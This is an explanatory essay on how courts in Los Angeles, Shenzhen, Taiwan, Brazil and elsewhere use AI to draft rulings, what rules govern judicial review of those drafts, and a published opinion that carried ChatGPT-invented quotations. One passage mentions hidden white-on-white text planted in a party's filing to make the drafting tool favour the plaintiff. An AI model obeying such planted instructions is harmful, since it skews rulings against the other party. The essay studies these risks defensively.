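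Suppose Ana Ruiz had sued Harlow Freight in Los Angeles. Harlow would file a demurrer, California's closest equivalent to a motion to dismiss. The judge or a research attorney would upload the complaint, the demurrer and Ruiz's response to Learned Hand. According to *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in Legaltech Hub's directory of legal software, the tool extracts the facts, identifies the disputed issues, organises each side's arguments and analyses them under the legal standard for that type of motion. It then writes a memo or a proposed order, with each citation linked to its source, and can use samples of the judge's earlier writing to shape the draft. The user can select any statement to see its source, ask follow-up questions and edit the text.

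The analysis by type of motion is meant to catch the kind of mistake that was worst in the Ruiz draft, which demanded proof at a stage when she didn't need any. If it works, it can catch mistakes that no citation check can. But the directory entry only lists this feature, and nobody has published a test of it.

The technical screening is a feature called Deep Verify. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, it checks every sentence of a generated order against the cited sources. Legaltech Hub lists three citation checks: whether the case exists, whether the page reference is right, and whether the decision supports the statement. The tool runs them on the parties' filings and its own drafts, which is sensible because an invented case in a lawyer's brief could easily end up in the ruling.

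Checking that a case exists mostly means looking it up. Verma found AI models much less reliable at the other two checks, particularly when the wrong case was on the right subject. Learned Hand's system may do better than the models in that test, but the company has not published a detection rate. However well Deep Verify works, it starts from the sentences in the draft, so it cannot catch an argument that the draft ignores.

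Klapper responds to doubts about accuracy by saying that judges don't have to trust the tool, because they can follow its links to the source of each statement. This is an advantage over an ordinary chatbot, though someone still has to read the sources.

Judges in the pilot must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. The duty to edit is a little odd, because a judge could meet it with a trivial change and a careful judge might find nothing to correct. The court does not appear to have said whether a research attorney must check the draft before the judge reads it, whether the judge must choose an outcome first, or what the system records.

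### Whether the Los Angeles tests involve live cases

Court officials have given two accounts of the pilot. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that the judges and attorneys mainly use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing involves only motions that judges have already decided, separate from live cases, and that the court was "several months, if not years" away from implementing such a tool. But the contract permits tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether plaintiffs knew about any testing on their cases.

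Both accounts could be true if the judges are writing practice rulings on old motions, but a rule about what must happen before a draft becomes a tentative ruling makes little sense for a motion that is already over. The court does not seem to have resolved the contradiction since.

Whether the court tests the tool on old or live motions affects what it can learn. Like Rodriguez's experiment, tests on old motions can't hurt anyone, but they show little about whether a draft sways a judge who hasn't decided yet. A live test could measure that if other judges decided similar motions without the tool, but a bad draft might then cause someone to lose their case.

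The court evaluates the tool every quarter. A spokesperson said the tool must meet the standards the court applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards are reasonable, but the court has not said how many unsupported citations it would tolerate or what result would make it stop using the tool. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results as of May 2026.

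Michigan's Supreme Court may have better evidence. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the court had signed a contract after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases. This is a good way to test a drafting tool, but the company released no figures with the announcement, so other courts can't learn much from it.

### Which motions, and the smaller pilot in Riverside

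In Los Angeles, the tool is for civil motions, including motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide a case without a trial, and motions to approve class-action settlements. The contract also allows its use for criminal motions to exclude evidence and motions by convicted people to reopen their cases.

At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool could someday help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. According to a judge who was there, the tool would write tentative decisions on whether each petition should go forward. Klapper and Slayton denied that the court had any such plan. The court's spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said the court had not begun it.

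These petitions would be a poor fit for two-stage review. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a public defender who specialises in them, points out that they can depend on the racial undertones of particular words. Technical screening can confirm that a prosecutor said the words, but no database records what they implied. The judge would therefore have to do almost all of the review, having already read the tool's tentative answer.

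Riverside County's court is running a much smaller test under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access, and they mainly use the tool to write research memos for judges. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said they don't use it for tentative rulings. An attorney therefore reads the AI's text before any judge does, a human check that Los Angeles has not promised. But the judge may not know which parts of the memo the attorney wrote.

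Galkin said the court had set no criteria for expanding the pilot because it was still finding out whether the tool helps its staff. When Klapper asked which work caused the most trouble, another Riverside executive named disputes over evidence-sharing and lawyers' fees. For criminal matters, the court suggested starting with the cases that have the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. A summary would save the most time in these cases, but checking it also takes longest and a missed fact could do the most harm.

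### Shenzhen

The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, a Chinese city of about 17 million people, built its own system and launched it on 28 June 2024 after a trial run that began in January, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The system covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to writing the judgment. Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that by late 2024 judges had used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its account is useful for how the system works but is unlikely to dwell on failures.

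If a lender sues over an unpaid loan, the system helps the court file the case and review the documents. It analyses the facts, picks out the main issues and retrieves similar judgments. During the hearing, it records what each side says and flags points that remain unclear. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told Xinhua that in one complex case the system had found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, which led to more questions and helped the court resolve a long dispute in a single hearing. After the hearing, the system drafts the judgment on an official template and proofreads it.

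The judge enters a view just before the system starts drafting. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe a three-step process in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. They consider this pattern typical and expect it to last.

The judge decides the case before the AI drafts the decision, but she has been seeing the AI's work since the case began. In the loan dispute, the software may already have listed the issues and chosen past cases for comparison. If the borrower says the signature is forged and the software leaves this off its list, the judge may settle on an outcome without giving the forgery claim much thought. She would still have made the decision herself, but the software's list would have influenced it.

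Other Chinese courts may follow a different order. CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* describes Zhao Yating, a judge in the city of Kunshan, who generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click after a hearing. She said that people still had to refine the language and style but that the reasoning and outcome were "highly satisfactory". Her praise for the outcome suggests that the software may have proposed it, rather than received it from her. Her comment also suggests that she spent her editing time on style rather than on the reasoning and outcome, which matter more to the losing party.

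Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, said that judges must review and modify what the AI writes and that the system makes the whole process traceable. A full record would be valuable, especially if it included the judge's initial decision and the time she entered it. The court does not appear to have said whether the system stores these details.

### What 744 cases a year leaves for each case

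The Shenzhen court reported that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, gives the increase over 2024 as 249 cases, so the 2024 average was 495. The national average that year was 354, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*.

A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has 2,000 hours. That allows about 4 hours and 2 minutes per case for 495 cases, or 2 hours and 41 minutes for 744, which is roughly three cases a day. In that time the judge has to read the file, hold any hearing, make the decision and review the draft.

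Faster drafting might explain most of the 81-minute fall in the time available per case. Xinhua reported that the system had cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If every case needs one such document, that saves about 55 minutes per case and leaves about 26 unexplained. Judges may have made up the rest through quicker filing and shorter hearings, by working longer days, or by spending less time reading and checking. The published figures don't show which, and this estimate is rough because some cases need several documents and others end without a judgment.

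Output per judge may not have risen by half. In 2024, Xinhua put the city's caseload at more than 700,000 a year for 1,173 judges, or nearly 600 each. The rise from 600 to 744 is only 24%. The two baselines may count different things, such as cases received and cases finished.

Early results show that the city's courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024 than a year earlier, but the monthly number per judge rose by 48.5%. If both figures cover the same cases and months, about 12% fewer judges must have been sharing the work. Part of the gain per judge would then come from having fewer judges, whatever effect the software had.

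None of this is evidence about quality, since a judge who signed every draft unread would also have excellent productivity figures. A better test would be for lawyers outside the court to review a random sample of judgments from before and after the launch, without knowing which were which. The share of judgments overturned on appeal would be less convincing evidence than usual, because the court that built the system also hears appeals from the city's district courts. If both levels rely on the same software, an appeal judge may miss the same error as the trial judge.

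Zheng reports that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will now get the system. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, has told legislators that AI must keep an "assistive" role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

### The claim that Chinese judges must explain why they reject AI advice

Since 2022, people have often repeated the claim that Chinese judges must give written reasons whenever they reject an AI recommendation. They usually trace it to Chen's article on China's court software. Chen cited Xu Jianfeng, the official who ran the Supreme People's Court's information centre, so Xu was describing his own institution's technology. Xu's paper also credited AI with cutting judges' average workload by more than a third.

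The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Xinhua's later account of Shenzhen describes the judge's duties in some detail but mentions only reviewing, modifying and deciding. The claim also fits badly with the order of work Liu and Li found there. If the judge decides first and the model writes reasons to match, there is no recommended outcome for the judge to reject.

Such a rule would also discourage judges from disagreeing with the software. A court that wants a useful record could ask judges for a sentence of explanation whether they agree or disagree.

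### Taiwan

Taiwan planned a much narrower system. The Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, commissioned Chunghwa Telecom to build software that would draft judgments for two offences, drunk driving and assisting fraud. Officials chose these offences because the facts are relatively simple and there is only one charge, according to *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a November 2023 note by the law firm Winkler Partners. The developers trained the model on judgments from 1996 to 2021.

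Suppose a driver denies the charge and says he drank only after parking. The judge would select options on a screen, such as guilty or not guilty, confession or denial, the applicable articles of law, and whether to cite the facts in the indictment (the prosecutor's formal accusation). The software would then write a complete draft with the verdict, sentence, facts and reasons. The judge could adopt, change or ignore it.

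Having the judge choose the verdict first is a good safeguard, but the menu has no place for the judge's reasons. If the judge selects "guilty" and "denial", the software has to write an explanation of why the court disbelieves the driver, which the judge may never have worked out. Schlegel's sample prompt requires more of the judge because it includes a blank for those reasons.

Sentencing is another weak point. The Judicial Yuan said that judges would determine the facts, the law and the sentence themselves. But Winkler Partners' examples of the options don't include the length of a sentence, while the finished draft contains one. Unless there was another field for it, the judge would have seen the software's number before choosing her own, and it could easily have influenced her choice.

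Some legislators called the system a potential "guilty judgement generator". The Judicial Yuan replied that a judge would still find the facts and make the decision. That is a fair answer about the verdict, but it doesn't address the written reasons for it.

In September 2023, the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups raised more specific objections, which the Taipei Times reported:

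- The software might draw only on the indictment and past judgments, without reading the case file.
- The Judicial Yuan had not said which years the training documents came from, or whether it or the contractor controlled the data.
- The system might not accurately record changes to a draft.
- The AI's reasons might contain errors that a judge couldn't detect.

The objection about the case file is probably the most serious, because an indictment gives only the prosecution's account. A receipt showing that the driver bought whisky after he parked would be in the file but perhaps not in the indictment. The draft could then match the indictment perfectly and leave out the whole defence. A judge who had heard the evidence might notice, but checking the draft against the indictment would not reveal the omission.

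The groups also wanted lawyers and prosecutors to be able to examine the training data. This would help them look for bias, such as unusually harsh sentences in one region's old judgments, but it wouldn't show whether a particular draft was right.

After the criticism, the Judicial Yuan postponed the trial from September to November 2023 and limited it to drunk driving cases in two district courts, Shilin and Tainan. Drunk driving accounted for 29,802 prosecutions in 2021, or 17.9% of criminal cases. No court had used the system on a real case by the start of November, and it is unclear whether the trial then went ahead. In June 2026, campaigners demanded rules on judgments ghostwritten by human assistants, which is weak evidence that the software had not taken over much of the drafting.

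### Brazil

Brazilian judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year. Ferrari and colleagues put this at about 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves less than 56 minutes for each ruling, even if the judge spends no time on hearings or interim orders. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the country's rules on AI in the courts, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

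Courts there have built several tools that write text:

| Tool | Court | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MARIA | Supreme Federal Court, the constitutional court | Drafts summaries and headnotes for the justices' opinions |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice, the highest court on other federal law | Helps write draft rulings and assess cases |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Drafts decisions and summaries from the case file and past rulings |
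| ChatJT | Labour courts | Helps judges write rulings that follow labour precedents |

MARIA's headnotes are the easiest of these drafts to review. A headnote is a short statement of what an opinion decided, so a justice who knows the opinion can quickly see whether it is accurate. ASSIS does more of the judge's work. It is connected to the court's case management system, and when a judge asks for a draft, it writes one from the case file and existing case law. The judge may or may not have decided the case before seeing the draft.

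Logos is meant especially for repetitive appeals, which are also the main target of Athos, an older program that groups appeals raising similar legal questions. Suppose 500 bank customers challenge the same fee, and the court has already ruled that the fee is lawful if the contract mentions it, but one customer's contract doesn't. A draft that treats her appeal like the other 499 would cite the right precedent and quote it exactly, but she would wrongly lose. A judge reviewing such drafts should therefore start by checking that the appeal belongs with the others, because rereading the paragraphs they share is unlikely to reveal anything.

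VICTOR, an older Brazilian system, helps the Supreme Federal Court find appeals that may raise one of 28 constitutional themes. It returns "inconclusive" when a classification is uncertain, and a civil servant makes the final determination in every case. Drafting tools could flag uncertainty in the same way. A fluent draft ruling contains no such warning, so the reviewer can't tell the easy cases from those in which the software's output was close to a guess.

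Brazil's national rules require a person to review AI text before it goes into a decision, and they forbid judges to ask generative AI what to decide. Courts must also register their AI tools on the national platform, Sinapses, and audit the high-risk ones. The register helps with supervision, but it doesn't record how a judge reached a particular ruling. It also gives supervisors little information about judges who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often through personal subscriptions.

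No Brazilian court appears to have published how often judges sign AI drafts unchanged. A court with a tool like ASSIS could easily measure this by using software to compare each draft with the signed ruling. Judges should sign many drafts unchanged when hundreds of appeals are nearly identical, but it would be more worrying if they did so just as often in unusual cases.

### The four systems compared

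| | Los Angeles | Shenzhen | Taiwan (2023 plan) | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical screening** | Deep Verify compares each sentence with its cited source | Automatic proofreading and official templates | No known screening step | Few public details |
| **Judge's review** | The judge must review and edit the draft, but may see it before deciding | The judge decides first, then revises the AI's reasons | The judge selects the verdict first, then adopts, changes or ignores the draft | A person must review AI text, and judges may not ask AI what to decide |
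| **Logging** | Not public | The court says the process is traceable but gives few details | Critics feared the system would not record changes accurately | Courts register and audit tools, but there is no known public record of drafts |
| **Published evidence** | No accuracy results as of May 2026 | Cases per judge and drafting times, with nothing on quality | No known trial results | Descriptions of the tools, but no known figure for drafts signed unchanged |

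## Rules on how judges must review AI drafts

Officials in Los Angeles, Shenzhen, Taiwan and Brazil all promise that a judge reviews the AI draft. Most written rules include the same promise, but few explain what the review involves. The rules differ most on whether AI may write a judge's reasons at all. The following are the main texts as of early December 2026.

| Where | Text | Force | May AI draft a judge's reasons? |
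|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Joint guidelines of the province's courts (August 2026) | Recommendations | No |
| England and Wales | Position statement (October 2026) and guidance (October 2025) | The judiciary's own policy | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning |
| India | Supreme Court's draft regulations (June 2026) | Still a draft | AI may help with drafting but may not decide |
| China | Supreme People's Court opinions (December 2022) | National court policy | Yes, as an aid |
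| Brazil | National Council of Justice Resolution 615 (March 2025) | Binding, except on the Supreme Federal Court | Yes, with the judge's instructions and review |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance (July 2025) | Advice, and each court sets its own policy | Depends on the court |
| California | Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80 (2025) | The rule is binding, but the standard for judges is advisory | Yes, unless the court bans it |
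| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Binding, but the relevant duties start in December 2027 | Yes, under the duties for high-risk systems |

### Whether AI may write the reasons

Quebec has the strictest rules. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that a judge there set aside a labour arbitrator's decision in 2026 because AI had helped to write the reasons. That August, the chief judges of the province's courts signed joint guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They advise judges not to use generative AI to write any part of their legal analysis, assess evidence or determine the outcome. This applies even when the judge decides first, so if Ana Ruiz's judge had settled on denying Harlow's motion and then asked an AI system to write up her reasons,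 as Schlegel proposes, she would be going against the guidelines.

Quebec judges may have AI revise text they have already written, but the courts expressly excluded draft judgments, so the permission is narrower than Lee reported. Lord Justice Birss has a chatbot check his judgments for inconsistencies, which would go against the Quebec courts' advice.

AI may still produce purely descriptive text, such as a summary of one witness's testimony, and the judge may use it in the descriptive part of a ruling after verifying all of it. The courts let AI report what someone said, but only the judge may choose what is relevant. This distinction works for a two-page letter but less well for 300 pages of testimony, because a summary has to leave most of the testimony out, and deciding what to leave out involves deciding what is relevant.

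Under the guidelines' confidentiality section, judges also should not give an AI tool their draft judgments, their notes on a pending case or anything protected by law. According to an optional self-assessment form attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. The section therefore comes close to banning judges from using AI tools on cases under deliberation.

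Formally, though, the guidelines are only advice. The Cour supérieure du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) calls them recommendations, while the chief judges insist that AI cannot do the judging "même en partie" (even in part). One passage of the guidelines also switches from "should not" to "must not". Most judges will probably follow advice that their own chief judge has signed, but the guidelines contain no penalty for those who don't.

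India's draft is more permissive. The Supreme Court's AI committee released it in June 2026, and it would cover every Indian court and tribunal. It permits AI-assisted drafting but bars AI from deciding cases, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the main prohibition, which bars courts from deciding anything "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or basing a ruling "solely" on AI output.

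Because of the words "alone" and "solely", a lawyer could argue that if Ruiz's judge skimmed the AI draft for two minutes and signed it, the order was lawful because a person took part. Regulation 20 separately forbids using AI to reach judgments or sentences or to determine whether a witness is credible. This might cover her case, depending on whether "reaching" a judgment includes proposing one that a judge then accepts.

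Indian judges do not yet have to follow the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). A notice of 16 June, attached to the draft, extended the public comment period. An association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). In November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft.

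China's Supreme People's Court told courts in its December 2022 opinions to support AI software that helps generate or review legal documents. Under Article 5, AI may never replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and judges may use its output only as a reference.

Article 5 also gives users the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop at any time. This is another reason to doubt the claim that Chinese judges must explain in writing why they reject AI advice. But Article 10 supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. A judge may feel less free to ignore the software if her superiors receive the warning.

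Brazil's Resolution 615 comes closest to giving legal weight to whether the judge decides before the AI drafts. It classes drafting support as low-risk if the judge supervises it, produces the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. A tool that reaches its own conclusions about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk and subject to stricter duties such as auditing. ASSIS, the Rio de Janeiro tool that drafts from the case file and past rulings, could therefore be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether the judge has given it the decision to write up.

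The judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. A judge who has worked out her reasons and has AI put them into prose could argue that it displaced nothing. This question may not come up soon, since the judiciary's pilots have covered tasks such as summaries, transcription and chronologies, with no mention of drafting judgments.

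### Who has to check the draft

The English position statement makes the judge responsible for the whole review. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its requirement that the responsible judge has "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. "Verified" seems to describe technical screening, "reviewed" the substantive review, and "approved" the signature, but this is an interpretation. The quoted sentence does not settle whether a judge can rely on a clerk who has looked up the citations.

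Among other things, the pilots tested how much human checking AI output needs. Those results would help a judge more than the three verbs, because they could show which outputs need to be reread in full.

Quebec's guidelines require the judge to independently verify anything the tool generates against the original source, which may be her own notes, the recording, the transcript, the document or the cited decision. This rule is the clearest answer in any of these texts to reading errors, which a clerk and a judge can each leave for the other to catch. The courts also warn that checking may take as much time as the tool saved.

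Under the rules, judges should also check the content, origin and format of a party's document before giving it to an AI tool. The document may contain hidden text that influences the tool, such as an instruction to favour the plaintiff in white letters on a white page. Checking the draft afterwards may not reveal why it favours one side.

Rules for judges don't automatically cover the people who write the first drafts. The English guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), applies to clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges. Under the separate rules for a conversational AI pilot in the Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, both judges and the lawyers supporting them must verify the output rigorously. But in Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating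 generative AI*, only three said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI. The magazine counted 21 with guidelines for lawyers and litigants.

California has separate provisions for judges' use of generative AI in deciding cases and in their other work. Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December that year. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct mistakes. It covers court staff in all their work, but judges only in work other than deciding cases, such as writing a speech or a staffing plan. When judges decide cases, Standard 10.80 applies, and it only sets out what they "should" do.

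A research attorney in Los Angeles who uses AI to draft a tentative ruling is therefore required to verify it, while the judge who adopts the ruling is only advised to. The standard does extend the judge's check to material that others have prepared for her.

The US federal courts have so far relied on interim guidance that their administrative office sent out on 31 July 2025. Robert Conrad, the office's director, described it in a letter to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance allows judges and staff to experiment with AI, cautions them against delegating decisions to it, and recommends that they independently verify everything it produces. It also reminds those who use AI or approve its use that they are accountable for the work. Each court can set stricter rules, which is why Judge Neals could ban AI drafting while Judge Rodriguez uses it.

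Rodriguez, Goddard, Schlegel, the Arizona appeals judge Samuel Thumma and the law professor Maura Grossman also published a guide for federal and state judges in August 2026. The guide, described in eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026), is not a rule but builds on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct. The code is a sensible starting point because judges already have ethical duties to be competent and to decide cases themselves, whatever tools they use.

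### Records and disclosure

In many cases, the parties will never learn that AI wrote a draft. The English guidance says that judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The US federal guidance suggests only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, and California's Standard 10.80 gives judges similar advice. Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure to the parties, although the self-assessment form asks whether a "hypothetical" disclosure of the AI use would harm public confidence.

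The disclosure rule in Los Angeles and Riverside takes its wording from Rule 10.430, which requires a notice only when the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot must edit every draft, so if they follow the pilot's rules, no tentative ruling from the tool will require a notice.

Courts tend to be stricter with lawyers than with judges. India's draft would require lawyers to tell the court when they use AI to prepare pleadings or evidence. A fair argument for the difference is that a lawyer is trying to persuade the court and has a motive to hide weak sources, whereas a judge publishes reasons that anyone can examine, and her deliberations are traditionally confidential. But a party who gets a tentative ruling has only a short time to object, and could use that time better if she knew that AI had written the section on her main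 argument.

In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Separating disclosure from record-keeping in this way seems a good idea. The record would let a court count AI-assisted rulings and draw a sample for review, though it wouldn't show whether the judge had decided the case before using AI.

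China's opinions require judicial AI to be traceable and open to testing, but they don't specify what a court must save for each case. On Quebec's form, a judge answers whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and whether she kept a record of it. If she answers no or isn't sure, the form advises her not to use AI. But the form is voluntary, and the courts say it has no normative force.

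### The EU AI Act

Unlike the court rules, the AI Act regulates AI systems as products. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a particular set of facts. A tool that drafted the Ruiz ruling would clearly qualify, but software that removes names from published judgments would not, because it doesn't affect the decision.

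Some tools in between are harder to classify. The Act exempts some tools that only improve work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text. A company might argue that its product only polishes a decision the judge has already made. That would be plausible for a grammar checker but much less so for a tool that supplies the reasons. A general chatbot is also hard to classify because its maker doesn't sell it for judging. A court that turned one into a drafting system could become the legal "provider" and take on the manufacturer's duties.

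Article 14 of the AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act does not name any other psychological bias, including anchoring.

A judge can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. If a provider placed a reminder above every draft not to trust the AI too much, the judge would probably have stopped reading it by the hundredth draft. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement, and argue that courts should interpret it as requiring measures that reduce the bias.

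The Act also gives this duty only to the provider, when the court that uses the system should at least share it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the court controls the judge's workload and training, which also affect automation bias. A court that gives a judge 744 cases a year can undo the benefits of a good interface. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should cover the causes a court controls.

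A violation would be difficult to prove, because one bad ruling rarely shows that a judge was biased towards the machine. She might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert evidence is the most realistic route, and suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the times at which people made their decisions. If a judge approved forty rulings in an hour, for example, it would be doubtful that she had reviewed them properly. A provider worried about automation bias might also go too far the other way and design a system that encourages people to reject good output.

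The Act does better on records and disclosure than most of the court rules. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and inform people when the system helps make decisions about them. The duty to inform covers only human beings, so Ruiz would have a right to know but Harlow Freight would not.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. Even then, supervisors will have limited power over courts. The Act forbids market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity, and each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies.

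### What "the judge remains responsible" settles

Nearly all of these texts contain a version of this formula. Quebec's guidelines add that no error can be blamed on the tool. China's opinions place final responsibility on the person who decides the case. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told legislators in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Regulation 8 of India's draft, quoted in Supreme Today AI's *Bridging Technology and Justice*, holds the officer who makes a decision with AI "exclusively" accountable for it.

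The formula establishes who is responsible for an error. Without it, a judge could blame the software company, which would reply that it had told the judge to check everything. It also prevents a judge from excusing a bad ruling by blaming a clerk or an intern.

But a judge who answers for an error faces few personal consequences. Suppose Ruiz's judge signs the AI draft, which wrongly dismisses her case. Ruiz can appeal, and the appeals court can reverse the order. She can't sue the judge for her lost wages, because American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings. She could file a misconduct complaint, but a legal mistake is not normally misconduct. All of this would also be true if a law clerk had written the draft, so the formula mostly restates the law as it was before AI.

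It leaves open how much reading is enough. Two judges might receive the same correct draft. One might spend 40 minutes on the complaint, the response and the main cases and agree with every word, while the other reads only the first and last paragraphs and signs. The orders would be identical, and both judges would be fully responsible for them. A duty to read the underlying documents would help, but the second judge could still claim to have read them, and it would be hard to prove that she hadn't.

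The lack of an independent way to check whether a ruling is correct makes this worse. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure. A bank that uses AI to approve loans eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a court usually learns that a ruling was wrong only if the loser appeals, and many losers can't afford to.

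Responsibility for a ruling makes judges more careful mainly when carelessness is likely to be discovered. In a hypothetical example, a judge signs 700 AI drafts a year, and 14 of them (2%) have the wrong outcome. If one in ten losing parties appeals, an appeals court will see one or two of those 14 rulings and will probably treat each as an ordinary mistake. The judge could therefore be fully responsible in a formal sense and still receive almost no warning that her reviews were failing.

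Another reason India's "exclusively" goes too far is that a judge may not have chosen the tool, its settings or her caseload. If court leaders buy poor software and expect her to finish a ruling every half hour, they should share responsibility for the result. England and Wales at least has a steering group that must assess the risks of new AI tools before judges can use them.

### The case for leaving the standard open

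These rules don't specify how a judge must read, and the most important reason for this is judicial independence. In November 2025, the UK justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that the judiciary is constitutionally independent and has set its own AI policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). If a ministry could dictate how judges review drafts and inspect their notes for compliance, it could pressure judges who rule against the government. A chief judge could also use those notes against a colleague she disliked.

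Cases also vary too much for a fixed minimum. Thirty minutes of review would be far too long for an unopposed request to move a hearing and far too short for a trial with 80 witnesses. If a checklist were long enough to cover both, judges would probably complete it without thinking. A detailed rule based on the weaknesses of 2024's AI models would already have judges looking for the wrong errors.

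These arguments are strong against prescribing how long or how closely a judge must read, but weaker against requiring a record. Courts already require judges to give reasons, hold hearings and meet deadlines, and few people think this threatens their independence. A rule could require the judge to write down a provisional outcome and two or three sentences of reasons before opening an AI draft, and have the software save the note with the time and the later edits. To protect the judge's deliberations, the court could seal the file and let only an appeals or disciplinary panel open it, for a stated cause.

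A judge could still write a careless note or copy the same sentence into every file, but an identical note in 200 files would be evidence of careless review. Quebec's courts have already written the two questions that such a rule would need, and would only have to make the answers compulsory in any court that lets AI draft decisions.

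## Published decisions that contained AI errors

None of the rules require courts to report how often judges miss mistakes in AI drafts, so most of what people know comes from published rulings that turned out to contain errors. Such an error shows that the review failed only if someone did the checks and missed it. If the court skipped the checks, the error is no evidence of how well they work.

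### Judge Neals's securities opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals's chambers issued an opinion that refused to dismiss a lawsuit against CorMedix, a company whose shareholders accuse it of lying about one of its drugs. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors:

- The opinion relied on three cases for the opposite of what they decided. It cited *Dang v. Amarin* as applying a doctrine that lets courts assume a company knew about problems with its main products. The court in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint.
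- It attributed at least five quotations to decisions that don't contain them.
- It quoted the company's chief executive as having "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", although nobody had alleged that he said so. It attributed a second invented statement to the company.
- It gave what was probably the wrong court and year for one of the three cases.

According to Judge Neals, his chambers mistakenly posted an early draft that an intern had researched with ChatGPT. If that is right, the court published the draft without technical screening or the judge's own review.

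Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, found the errors and wrote to the court on 22 July. CorMedix had lost the motion but wasn't asking Judge Neals to reconsider. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and later issued a final one, with a footnote acknowledging that a preliminary draft had gone out by mistake.

Within three weeks, shareholders suing a different drug company had filed a notice citing the opinion to their own court as supporting authority. After the other side's law firm pointed out some of the errors, the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the notice.

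The normal review might not have caught all of these errors. A text search would have exposed the false quotations, but catching the misstated outcomes would have required reading the cited cases closely. Because the review never took place, the incident doesn't show whether Neals's staff normally read cited cases that closely.

### Judge Wingate's two versions of one order

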